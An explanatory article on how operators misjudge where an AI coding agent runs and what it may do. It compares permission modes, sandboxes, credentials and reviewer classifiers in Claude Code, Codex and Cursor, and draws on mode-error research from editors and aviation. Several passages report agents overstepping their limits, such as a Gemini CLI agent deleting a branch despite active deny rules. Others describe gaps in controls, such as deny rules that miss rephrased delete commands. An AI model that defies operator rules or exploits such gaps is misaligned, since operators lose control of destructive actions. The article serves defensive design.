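# Operator confusion about where an AI agent is running and what it is permitted to do

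## AI agents, sandboxes, permissions and mode errors

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal that a person has set. The operator is the person who starts, supervises or approves that work. Suppose an operator has two identical-looking windows open, each running the same agent. In the first, the agent is connected to a disposable test copy of a company's customer database. In the second, it is connected to the live database that the company's customers are using. The operator types "clear out the old records". The agent would take the same steps in either window, but in the first it would delete several thousand rows that nobody needs, while in the second it would delete the company's order history.

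Engineers call the database that real users depend on production, or the live system. A copy used for testing is called staging or development. People confused the two long before AI agents existed, but an agent makes the mistake more harmful because it keeps acting after the operator stops typing.

### What an agent can reach

A chatbot answers in text, and the person decides what to do with the answer. An agent also has tools, which let the model read and change files, run commands and send requests to outside services. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers information, acts, checks the result and starts again, sometimes for dozens of steps. Asked to "fix the failing tests", it might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The operator doesn't choose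 these steps. In the database example, the agent likewise decides which records count as old and which command to use to remove them.

The guide's rule of thumb for the agent's reach is "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The loop and the tools stay the same wherever the agent runs, but where the code executes and how the operator interacts with the agent can change, for instance through a terminal, a desktop program or a web page. This consistency is convenient, but it also means that an operator who uses the same interface for everything can end up with two similar-looking windows in which the agent can destroy different things.

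Sandboxes and permission modes both limit an agent's actions. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a separate machine, on the files and networks an agent's commands can reach. Any attempt to write outside the boundary fails, whatever its purpose. Sandboxes range from a wrapper around single commands to a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A permission mode is a setting for which actions an agent can take without asking first. In a cautious mode, the agent stops before each edit or command and shows an approval prompt, where the operator allows or refuses that one action. In a permissive mode, the agent goes ahead without asking, or a second program screens the action in the operator's place.

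*Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture, teaches students to ask what any such product can access and when it must ask permission. The two answers vary independently. An agent that asks before every command may still be able to reach every file on the machine once the operator clicks yes, while one that never asks may run inside a container (a walled-off environment on a shared computer) with nothing of value in it. Operators therefore can't tell how confined or dangerous an agent is from how often it asks.

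A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on another system, so an agent with a credential can affect systems beyond the machine it runs on. Suppose a sandbox permits traffic to a cloud provider, and the agent can read a file containing an access token for that provider. One command can then erase cloud storage without touching any forbidden file on the operator's laptop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, says that agents use such keys and tokens to identify themselves to services and to one another. It also warns that the privileges an organisation assigns to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

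Anthropic advises anyone who runs its agent, Claude Code, in a container to check which credentials the agent can reach from inside. In its own cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and passes in a substitute with narrower access. Damage outside the sandbox is also harder to undo. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the operator can rewind the edit, but Anthropic offers no such rewind for databases, outside services or software already released to users.

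In the two-windows example, both agents might run in the same sandbox and permission mode and differ only in their credentials, with one holding the password to the test copy and the other the password to the live database. An agent's effective permissions are what it can currently do under its combined permission mode, sandbox, rules and credentials. An operator can't determine them from the permission mode alone.

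### Modes, slips and mistakes

Research on human error describes this situation in terms of modes. A mode is a system state in which the same input has a different effect than it has in another state. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. A viewer presses the "VCR" button, starts a film, hears the telephone ring and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because muting is a command for the television and the remote is still set to control the video recorder. The remote has no display, and its buttons look the same in every mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

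Pressing "mute" there is a mode error, an action that would suit the mode the person believes the system is in but not its actual mode. The psychologist Donald Norman took the name from text editors in which the same keys could enter text or give commands. Mode awareness is knowing which mode the system is in, what the system does in that mode and what will change the mode.

Products use "permission mode" for one setting, but in the psychological sense an agent's mode includes everything that changes the effect of the operator's input, including the machine it runs on and the credentials it holds. That input may be a typed request, a click on an approval prompt, or no action at all, as when an operator leaves the agent running unattended. Because leaving it unattended is sensible in a test environment but reckless in a live one, an operator who confuses the two can make a mode error by failing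 to stop the agent.

Errors also differ in where they begin. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. A mistake starts earlier, in the intention or in the person's understanding of the system. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason separates the two by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error was a slip or a lapse of memory. If they did but missed the goal because the plan was inadequate, it was probably a mistake. The act may look the same in both cases. In an example from *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (Johnson, 2020), an employee who means to click "Reply" but hits "Reply All" has slipped, while one who chooses "Reply All" and later learns that outsiders on the list have read company secrets has made a mistake.

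Confusion about an agent can be a slip or a mistake. An operator who knows that the right-hand window is live but absent-mindedly types into it after a meeting has made a slip. It is a mistake if the operator believes that both windows hold test copies because the colleague who set them up never said otherwise. The keystrokes and the loss are the same in both cases.

The line between slips and mistakes is less clear than these cases suggest. Norman classes mode errors as slips, but he also observes that the person's intention and execution are sound and the fault lies in how they classified the situation. By Reason's test, that comes close to a mistake. For an operator and an agent, it is more useful to ask whether the operator had the right knowledge and failed to recall it, or never had it, because the remedies differ. A red border around the live window may help an operator who forgot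 that it was live, but it does little for one who does not know what red means.

An operator may never have learned that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only part of what the agent does. The sandbox, called the "sandboxed Bash tool", confines the commands that the agent runs in a shell, the text interface to the operating system. Anthropic explains that the agent's built-in file tools still run directly on the operator's machine, as do the servers that connect it to outside services and the hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. An operator who turns the sandbox on could therefore wrongly conclude that the whole agent is sandboxed, and an accurate "sandbox on" label would not correct the mistake. Some operators also believe that a newly installed agent is already confined to the project folder, a mistake common enough that UT Austin teaches against it, but Claude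 Code's sandbox is off by default.

Such beliefs matter because people are less cautious when they think an agent is contained. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82.2% of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. This is reasonable if the environment really is isolated.

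### A false alarm in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, an error much like the two-windows error occurred on a public warning system. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), prepared for the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, describes what happened. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency began an unannounced missile drill at a change of shift. Posing as the US military's Pacific Command, the supervisor telephoned the incoming officers and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but included the sentence "this is not a drill" in between. One officer opened the alert software, chose a live alert template from a menu that listed live and test templates together, and clicked "yes" on a confirmation prompt that was worded the same for tests and real alerts. Phones across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic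 missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels.

In a written statement, the officer reported hearing "this is not a drill", missing the word "exercise", and believing the threat. If that is true, sending the alert was a mistake, an action that fitted a wrong understanding of events. If the officer knew it was a drill and chose the wrong line in the menu, it was a slip. The regulator's staff could not interview the officer and left the question open, and Johnson also calls it unclear.

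The right fix depends on whether the officer made a slip or believed a missile was on its way. Wiley criticised the software for not separating its test and live environments, and noted that other alert products distinguish the two with watermarks, colours and distinct numbering. Those cues could well have stopped a slip, but an officer who believed the threat was real would have looked for the live screen and used it. The agency's other new rule, that two officers must validate every alert and test, might have worked in either case, because the colleagues in the room had understood that the call was an exercise.

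### Operator error, disobedient agents and broken controls

Plenty of the harm agents cause doesn't come from operator confusion. An agent may do something its instructions forbid, or a control may fail even though the operator understands it correctly and has switched it on. From outside, operator confusion, disobedience and a broken control can all look like an agent deleting something it should have left alone.

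*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public problem reports about three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and compares the boundary each person relied on with the boundary the software enforced. In 3 of the 30, a control was broken. One Gemini CLI user had written rules forbidding dangerous commands, including the deletion of branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and had confirmed in the tool's own listing that 14 rules were active. The agent still deleted a branch twice, although the operator had made no error.

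In 17 episodes the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In 5 the person did not know that the agent or tool could do the thing. In the remaining 5 the person treated a written instruction as though the software enforced it, when a model reads such an instruction and may not comply. These last cases are the hardest to assign. Another Gemini CLI user told the agent, in effect, to leave recent files alone, show the old ones first and then delete them, and it deleted thousands of current notes. The request had no punctuation, and a commenter thought it could be misread. Yan recorded the case as an ambiguous instruction together with a missing confirmation step, rather than as simple disobedience.

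The split of 3 against 27 is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of how often each kind occurs. Yan chose episodes that were well documented, coded all of them alone, and accepted one of the three broken controls on the basis of the reporter's own count of log entries. "Operator error" here means only that the operator's belief differed from the facts. The operator may not be to blame, since the product may have given them no way to know what the agent could reach.

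One incident can contain all three failures. In the example of the two windows, suppose the operator mistakes the live window for the test copy and types the request there. The project's instruction file tells the agent to list records before deleting them, but the agent skips this step. The settings show an active rule that blocks deletions on the live database, but a software fault means the rule is never checked. If any one of the three had gone right, the records might have survived. Someone who investigates only the agent's conduct will retrain or replace the agent and leave the two identical windows in place for the next operator.

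The operator's part in the incident raises the question of when operators misjudge what an agent can reach, and which signals prevent that. Disobedience and faulty software have separate remedies. Any answer has to account for how late people notice the problem. Yan collected 30 episodes, and nobody in them reported noticing a problem before the action began. In 16 of them, the person noticed only after damage had occurred. The selection exaggerates this lateness because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, which leaves out most of the operators who saw that they were in the live window and stopped in time.

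## The settings that decide what an agent can affect

Suppose that the agent in one of the two windows has worked out how to clear the old records and has written a command that connects to a database and deletes rows. Five settings determine whether any rows disappear, and the command usually meets them in this order:

1. A rule may settle the matter at once. A deny rule blocks any command that matches it, and an allow rule lets a matching command run without a question.
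2. If no rule applies, the permission mode determines whether the agent must ask, and whether the operator or another program answers.
3. Once the command starts, the sandbox limits which files it can change and which network addresses it can contact.
4. The database server checks the credential. A password with read-only rights produces an error, while one with full rights deletes the rows.
5. The address in the command, or in a configuration file that the command reads, determines whether those rows belong to the test copy or the live database.

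The deletion succeeds only if all five allow it. Loosening one setting may therefore change nothing. For example, an agent that never asks for permission still can't delete from a database if its password only allows reading.

The settings also affect one another. In several products, an allow rule or a yes to an approval prompt lets a command run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox limits only what the agent can do without that permission.

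### Codex: sandbox mode and approval policy

Operators of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, set two controls separately. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them as the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can reach, and the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for approval.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide defines three sandbox modes. In "read-only", Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In "workspace-write", it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace, which is the project folder plus some temporary folders. "Danger-full-access" removes the file and network boundaries.

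The two main approval policies are "on-request", where Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside, and "never", where it doesn't ask. A stricter policy, "untrusted", made Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has since retired it.

The effect of the "never" approval setting depends on the sandbox. With "read-only", the agent can only read files, because it can't ask for permission to do more. Under "on-request" in the same sandbox, the operator could approve a file edit with one click. With "danger-full-access", "never" lets the agent change, without asking, anything the operator's account can change. OpenAI calls this combination "full access".

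Each sandbox mode also has smaller settings. In "workspace-write", Codex can't change the folder that holds the project's version history, and its commands have no network access by default. If the operator turns the network on, commands can contact any address unless a separate filter is also on. The filter does nothing while the network is off, so an operator who sees "filter on" still doesn't know whether the agent has a connection. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends "workspace-write" with prompts on request. In any other folder, it recommends "read-only".

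Rules can then let specific commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff run Codex, with rules that let common harmless commands run there without an approval prompt. Its examples are commands that view proposed code changes on GitHub or inspect programs running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed as one system. These commands only read, but an equally short rule could allow a command that writes, and the sandbox would still be in "workspace-write" mode. OpenAI's administrators also restrict staff to the "read-only" and "workspace-write" modes, and staff can't override this.

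Codex on Windows once had no sandbox, so approval was the only control. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that in September 2025 users had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access. A sandbox adds a middle option, letting the agent work unsupervised on things it can't badly damage. Bolin (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that Codex now enforces file and network limits on Windows as well as macOS and Linux.

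When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, it works in a container on OpenAI's servers and can't reach the operator's own computer. Passwords and keys that the operator has configured as secrets are available while the container starts up, but OpenAI removes them before the agent begins. The agent works offline unless the operator has enabled internet access.

### Automatic review

When Codex asks to leave the sandbox, the operator normally approves or denies the request. With automatic review on, a separate AI agent does this instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The writable folders, network limits and protected files stay the same.

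Suppose the sandbox blocks the live database's address, and the agent asks to connect anyway. With manual approval, a prompt appears and the agent waits. With automatic review, the request goes to the reviewing agent along with a condensed transcript of the session. The command runs only if the request is approved, and it has the same access whether a person or the reviewing agent approved it.

Manual approval and automatic review can differ, though, in how likely they are to allow an action and in what the operator knows. If the operator is at lunch, an agent that needs manual approval can't connect to the live database until they return, whereas automatic review may allow the connection before they are back.

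The reviewer also sees only requests that would otherwise have paused for a person, such as a request to make a blocked network connection or edit a file outside the permitted folders. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. If the operator has turned on unrestricted network access and the live database's password is in the project folder, the agent can delete live data without approval from the operator or the reviewer.

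If a review crashes or times out, Codex doesn't run the action, and it stops the current task after three denials in a row. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can still make mistakes, and recommends using it with a well-chosen sandbox, not instead of one.

### Claude Code: asking and limiting

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic keeps separate from the limits that a sandbox, container or virtual machine imposes.

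In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Accept-edits mode lets it change files in the working folder and run some common file commands there without asking, including the one that deletes files. In plan mode, it investigates and proposes changes, and edits normally stay blocked until the operator approves the plan. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the operator's place. Don't-ask mode refuses every action that would otherwise have caused a prompt, although its name sounds permissive. Bypass-permissions mode runs almost everything immediately, though by default it still stops for a few actions, such as deleting the operator's home folder.

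A mode can also have a different effect when no one is there to answer prompts. In an open terminal, Claude Code's Manual mode lets the operator approve an action with a keystroke. If a script starts Claude Code in that mode with no one present, the software denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass-permissions, but they match a command as written, so a rule against the standard delete command won't match a short Python program that deletes the same files. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its built-in check for dangerous deletions, which covers two deletion commands and misses others that do the same damage. An operating-system sandbox doesn't have this weakness because it blocks the write, however the agent phrased the command.

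Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and those commands can still delete the working folder. By default, the agent can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass-permissions mode the retry needs no approval. A stricter sandbox setting turns off these retries, so an operator who combines the sandbox with bypass-permissions mode to get fast but contained work needs that setting too.

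In auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow each action. By default, it blocks many actions, including production deployments, changes to the structure of production databases, and mass deletion in cloud storage. It allows the agent to read passwords from a project's settings file and send them to the services they belong to. Programs under development ordinarily do this, but an agent would log in to the live database the same way.

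The classifier may also lack the information it needs to tell the two databases apart. When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it leaves out the results of earlier commands so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision. This also removes any output that identifies the database as production. Codex's reviewer receives relevant command output, which can include both such clues and hostile text.

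An operator can type a limit into the conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that break it. However, the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

### Which mode a Claude Code session starts in

When an operator opens a new session in a terminal, Claude Code takes its starting mode from the option in the launch command, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the mode set in a settings file, or the built-in default if no file sets one. If several settings files set a mode, a project or organisation file overrides the operator's personal file.

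A project's settings can therefore override an operator's own preference without the operator changing any settings. For example, if an operator has chosen Manual mode in their personal settings file but opens a colleague's project whose settings file specifies accept-edits, the session starts in accept-edits mode. The agent can then delete files in that project's folder without asking.

Anthropic has limited what a project's settings file can do. If the file specifies bypass-permissions, the session starts in Manual instead. If it specifies auto, Claude Code ignores that setting, skips the operator's personal file, and uses the built-in default, which in a terminal is normally auto on current versions. An operator who prefers Manual could therefore open a project that specifies auto and end up in auto, even though Claude Code ignored the project's setting.

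The built-in default changed from Manual to auto during 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscription plans, and from version 2.1.283 auto became the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this default puts an operator in auto mode. In a terminal, it appears once, at the top of the session. Someone who learned the product in the spring, or who missed the notice, could reasonably expect a new session to ask before running commands.

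The starting mode also depends on how the operator opens the project. The VS Code extension chooses the starting mode by its own order of precedence, which doesn't include the project's settings. If a team sets plan mode in those settings, sessions in the terminal will start in plan mode, but a colleague who opens the same project through the extension may start in auto.

The operator can change mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, and the status bar shows the current mode. Pressing Shift+Tab while the agent is still planning takes the session out of plan mode, but pressing it when a finished plan is waiting for approval approves the plan, and the agent starts to edit.

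### Cursor: a sandbox for shell commands

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its run modes combine choices that Codex keeps separate. In Auto-review, the mode that Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends for most people, actions on the operator's list of trusted commands run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier checks the rest. Allowlist mode has no classifier. Trusted actions run, the sandbox is optional, and other actions need the operator's approval. Run Everything has neither a sandbox nor a classifier.

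The sandbox covers only supported shell commands. Cursor's agent can also fetch web pages and use tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. In Auto-review, those calls go to the classifier unless the operator has listed them as trusted. The sandbox would not stop the agent from deleting customer records through a connected database tool.

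A sandboxed command may also have more access than the term implies. By default, Cursor lets sandboxed commands contact a long list of internet domains that programmers commonly need, including every address ending in googleapis.com, where Google provides access to its cloud services. Cursor's default read setting also lets the agent read files outside the project without asking, although some protected files remain off limits. If one of the readable files contains a usable Google Cloud key, a sandboxed command could delete cloud storage. The classifier would not review that command, because it reviews only what runs outside the sandbox.

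Cursor also changed its modes in 2026. On 22 May it stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users, and a week later it made Auto-review the recommended default. On 1 October it added a read setting that makes the agent ask before opening files outside the project. None of these modes apply to Cursor's cloud agents, which never ask for approval because each runs on its own machine.

### Six combinations compared

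For six plausible set-ups, the table applies the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor describe. "After a yes" means a person, or a reviewing model if one is in use, must approve the action first.

| Set-up | What it can change on the operator's machine | What it can change on a remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in "workspace-write", asks on request, network off, no connected apps or exception rules | The project and temporary folders. Anything else after a yes | Nothing, until a yes to network access |
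| Codex in "read-only", never asks, no connected apps or exception rules | Nothing | Nothing |
| Claude Code in Manual mode, no sandbox, live database password in the project folder | Anything the operator's account can change, after a yes | Any data the password gives it the right to change, after a yes |
| Claude Code in plan mode, in a terminal session where bypass-permissions is available, no sandbox, same password | Almost anything the operator's account can change, without asking | Any data the password gives it the right to change, without asking |
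| Cursor in Auto-review, default network list, readable Google Cloud key | The project and temporary folders. Anything else after a yes | Whatever the key permits on Google Cloud, without asking |
| Claude Code in bypass-permissions mode, in a disposable container with no shared folders, no credentials for other services, and network access only to Anthropic | Nothing outside the container | Nothing beyond its own exchanges with Anthropic |

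Plan mode looks strict, but in that kind of session it relies on Anthropic's instruction to the model not to edit while planning. The software doesn't enforce the instruction, so an attempted edit goes through. An agent can do the least damage here in the "never asks" and bypass-permissions set-ups, even though both look loose.

A container's safety depends on what the operator puts in it. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

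### The same names in different products

The word "permission" means different things in Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, a permission mode controls when the agent asks for approval. OpenAI's *Config basics* describes a Codex permission profile as a reusable set of file and network limits. An operator who switches from Claude Code to Codex and looks for the "permissions" setting may change the sandbox limits when they meant to change the approval prompts.

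The word "default" is just as unreliable. In Claude Code's settings files, the value "default" means Manual mode, although most new sessions no longer start there. In the ChatGPT desktop program, which can run Codex's local tasks, "default permissions" means the agent works inside the workspace and asks before leaving it. *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, from the French company Mistral, gives "accept-edits" as the default for its coding agent, Vibe Code. Claude Code has a mode with the same name, but Mistral's is narrower because it lets the agent edit files without asking and still requires approval for most shell commands, including deletions.

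"Auto" covers a wider range of behaviour:

- Codex's "Auto" preset lets the agent work inside the workspace, and the operator still answers requests to leave it.
- Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, whether or not a sandbox is on.
- "Auto-review" in Codex checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In Cursor, the same name covers the whole arrangement of trusted list, sandbox and classifier.
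- Mistral's "auto-approve" runs every action with no review at all.

Mistral calls its version of model review "smart approve" and describes it as "a classifier, not a sandbox". An action that the classifier labels safe runs with the full access of the operator's account. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a comparable setting called "assisted", which became generally available in October (GitHub, 2026).

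OpenAI also uses two names for one setting. It is "Approve for me" in the desktop program's menu and "Auto-review" in the settings, according to OpenAI's Chinese-language guide, *权限* ("Permissions"). Amazon's coding tool Kiro added its own "Approve for me" in November 2026. In Kiro, a model reviews any action that the user's rules don't cover (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). OpenAI's mode with the same name reviews only actions that need approval to go beyond the sandbox, so a file deletion inside the project could be reviewed in Kiro but not in Codex.

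In Claude Code's "plan" permission mode, the agent may still run shell commands to explore the project. For planning in Codex, OpenAI suggests the "read-only" sandbox, which the operating system enforces. Someone who treats the two as equivalent may expect a technical barrier in Claude Code, but in some sessions the only restriction is an instruction to the model.

The most permissive settings also differ between products. "Full access" in Codex removes the prompts and the sandbox, and Cursor's Run Everything also has no sandbox. Claude Code's bypass-permissions mode removes most prompts but leaves deny rules in force. It also doesn't remove a container or virtual machine the operator is running the agent in.

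## What research on mode errors found in text editors and aircraft

Psychologists and engineers studied mode errors first in text editors and then in airliners. Editor users mostly lost track of a mode they had chosen themselves. Airline pilots also had to keep track of mode changes the autopilot made on its own, which is closer to supervising an AI agent.

### Norman's theory of action slips

In his 1981 paper on slips, Norman examined about 1,000 recorded errors, 200 of them from his own collection. He explained them using schemas, which are organised pieces of memory that control practised actions. An intention such as driving home activates one high-level schema, which activates others for steering, braking and following the route. A schema runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger well enough, though a very active schema can run on a poor match.

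This lets a driver talk to a passenger while following a familiar route with little thought, but it allows errors. Norman gives the example of driving to a fish shop along a route that is mostly the same as the drive home. The turn-off needs its own schema, which must be active when the driver reaches it. If the schema has faded by then, the driver misses the turn-off and goes home without the fish.

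That driver had the right intention but failed to carry it out, whereas a mode error begins with an intention based on a misreading of the situation. Most of Norman's examples of mode errors came from computers. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" while the program expected commands could destroy the whole manuscript, along with the usual means of undoing the damage. In Xerox's Bravo editor, typing "edit" in command mode replaced the whole document with the letter "t", because "e" selected everything, "d" deleted it, and "i" began an insertion.

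The theory also helps explain why people are slow to notice a mode error. To catch a slip, a person has to compare what they did with what they intended, and Norman argues that this check can't detect a fault in the intention itself. He describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and who kept repeating the request while the passenger grew more confused. Norman suggests that the driver was checking only how the word was pronounced. Similarly, an operator who types "clear out the old records" into the live window won't find the error by rereading the request, because the wording is what they intended.

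Norman's collection shows which kinds of slip occur, but he gave no percentages for them because observers record some errors and miss others.

### Three rules for designers

Norman turned the theory into design advice two years later, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). He advised designers to reduce mode errors by avoiding modes where they can, marking the remaining ones distinctly, and using different commands in different modes, so that a command given in the wrong mode does no harm.

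Avoiding modes can be inconvenient. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes people, including pilots, who threw away their universal remote controls and went back to one remote per device because they preferred the clutter to the constant errors. The equivalent for an agent's operator would be a separate machine, with its own credentials, for all work on live systems.

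Eliminating modes entirely may be impossible. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) point out in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* that even the supposedly modeless Apple Macintosh had them. Typing usually did little when nothing on the desktop was selected, but it could rename a selected file.

Labelling modes helps only if the label includes what the user needs to know. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, which summarises Norman's 1983 advice, calls for the system's state to be clearly available, ideally unambiguous, and shown together with the user's options. The word "auto" in an agent's status bar identifies only the permission mode, so it doesn't meet this standard.

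Norman's third rule protects someone who has already misread the mode. If Bravo had required a control key with each command letter, typing "edit" in command mode would have been harmless. Sellen and colleagues note that many experienced users of vi, another text editor, guard against mode errors by pressing the Escape key to make sure they have left text-entry mode, since an unnecessary press only produces a beep.

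Agents do badly on this third rule. Operators make requests in ordinary language that works in every window, so a request meant for the test copy is also valid on the live database. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab isn't safe to press when in doubt either, because it can approve a waiting plan.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and system, not simply a human error or a machine failure. A clear label helps the person keep track of the current mode, and separate commands limit the harm when they lose track.

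### Machines that change mode by themselves

The text editors in Norman's examples changed mode when the user gave a command. A car's cruise control can also change mode without a command, as Andre and Degani show with an incident that happened to Degani.

On a rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to match traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 for some ten miles. Nothing in the car showed that the cruise control was still engaged, and he forgot about it. At his exit he lifted his foot, planning to coast down the ramp and take the bend at the end slowly. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control took over again. Degani lost control as the car sped into the junction, which happened to be empty.

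The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was engaged or only switched on. If it had only been switched on, the driver would have been right to lift his foot, because the car would have kept slowing. But it was engaged and he was overriding it, so lifting his foot let the cruise control set the speed again.

Andre and Degani conclude that a person needs three things to predict what a machine will do next:

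- an accurate model of its states and of what moves it from one to another
- a way to sense the events that cause those changes
- a way to keep track of its current state.

They argue that the display should do the last of these jobs so that the person doesn't have to rely on memory. In Degani's car, a driver who fully understood the cruise control but had forgotten setting it could not have known whether the car would keep slowing or speed up.

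In *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995) trace mode problems in general to three sources: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and failing to predict what the next mode change will do. An operator can therefore identify the mode correctly and still make a mistake. For example, someone who sees "plan" in Claude Code's status bar may not know that the agent can still run shell commands in that mode.

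Degani and colleagues also describe a complex machine as a set of components, each with its own modes. The machine's state is the combination of modes active at that moment, so the number of possible states is found by multiplying the number of modes in each component. Codex, for example, has three sandbox modes and two main approval policies, or six combinations. If the agent may hold the password to either the test copy or the live database, there are twelve. A label that shows only the approval policy leaves six of them possible.

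### Airline pilots and the flight management system

An airliner's flight management system can steer the aircraft along a planned route and altitude profile. Pilots enter the route on a keyboard unit, or dial in single targets, such as an altitude or heading, on a separate panel. Small labels on another display show which modes are active. The system changes mode when a pilot tells it to. It also changes mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a target, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

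For the NASA report *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had flown an average of 7,714 hours, including 944 on that aircraft. Of these pilots, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it still had modes and features they didn't understand.

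Experience on the aircraft seemed to help. Among pilots with at least 1,200 hours on it, 67% disagreed that there were modes they didn't understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report had more reason to reply, so the percentages may overstate how common the confusion was. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, about 55% reported surprises, but only about 20% said there were modes they didn't understand.

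Sarter and Woods put more weight on the incidents that pilots described. Pilots made 28 reports of what Sarter and Woods call uncommanded mode transitions. Most often, the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, which pushed the airspeed outside its permitted range. The system then switched to another mode to protect the aircraft. The rate of climb or descent could change dramatically although nobody had touched the controls, and pilots found the switch hard to follow on their displays.

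Other surprises came from outdated entries in the computer. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew didn't correct the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the displayed descent point, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots found the cause and started down, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This set off an air traffic control alert, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

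In nine reports, a value entered in one place hadn't carried over to another. For instance, pilots would lower the cruising speed on one page of the computer, but a separate page kept the original speed for the descent. When the aircraft began to descend, it sped up, although the pilots expected it to slow.

In another 54 reports, the computer rejected pilots' entries because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, each of which required a different format for the same restriction. The "Invalid Entry" message didn't help pilots find the right format. Some of these problems contributed to aircraft breaking their altitude limits.

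Sarter and Woods also watched 10 crews learn the aircraft on a simulator, in 15 sessions of about three hours each. The pilots flew complete flights, with system failures added later in the course, while an observer recorded their errors and discussions with the instructor. Most had mastered the basics after the first three stages of the course, but in the later stages they still had trouble keeping track of mode changes they had not commanded and knowing how to leave certain modes. A pilot who could describe how the automatic throttles worked in a normal take-off might be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

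The observations support the survey because they showed the same kinds of difficulty without relying on what pilots chose to report. Neither study measured how many mode errors occurred per flight.

Together, the two studies show why the problem had changed since the early text editors. An editor user who remembered their last mode command could work out the current mode. An aircraft's mode could also depend on whether it had reached its altitude, whether its speed had gone outside the limits, and what the crew had entered an hour earlier, so pilots had to monitor changes the machine made itself as well. Wiener summed up pilots' most common questions as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

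According to Sarter and Woods, the confusion likely arose because the displays gave weak feedback, with the necessary information scattered across several screens and pages, and because many pilots did not fully understand how the modes interacted. Mode changes were also most frequent during climb and descent, when crews were busiest.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) had similarly blamed inadequate feedback rather than automation itself. Aviation has not solved the problem since. Barshi, who surveyed research from 1989 to 2024, writes that people "continue to struggle with the supervisory role".

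### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 from the French airline Air Inter hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

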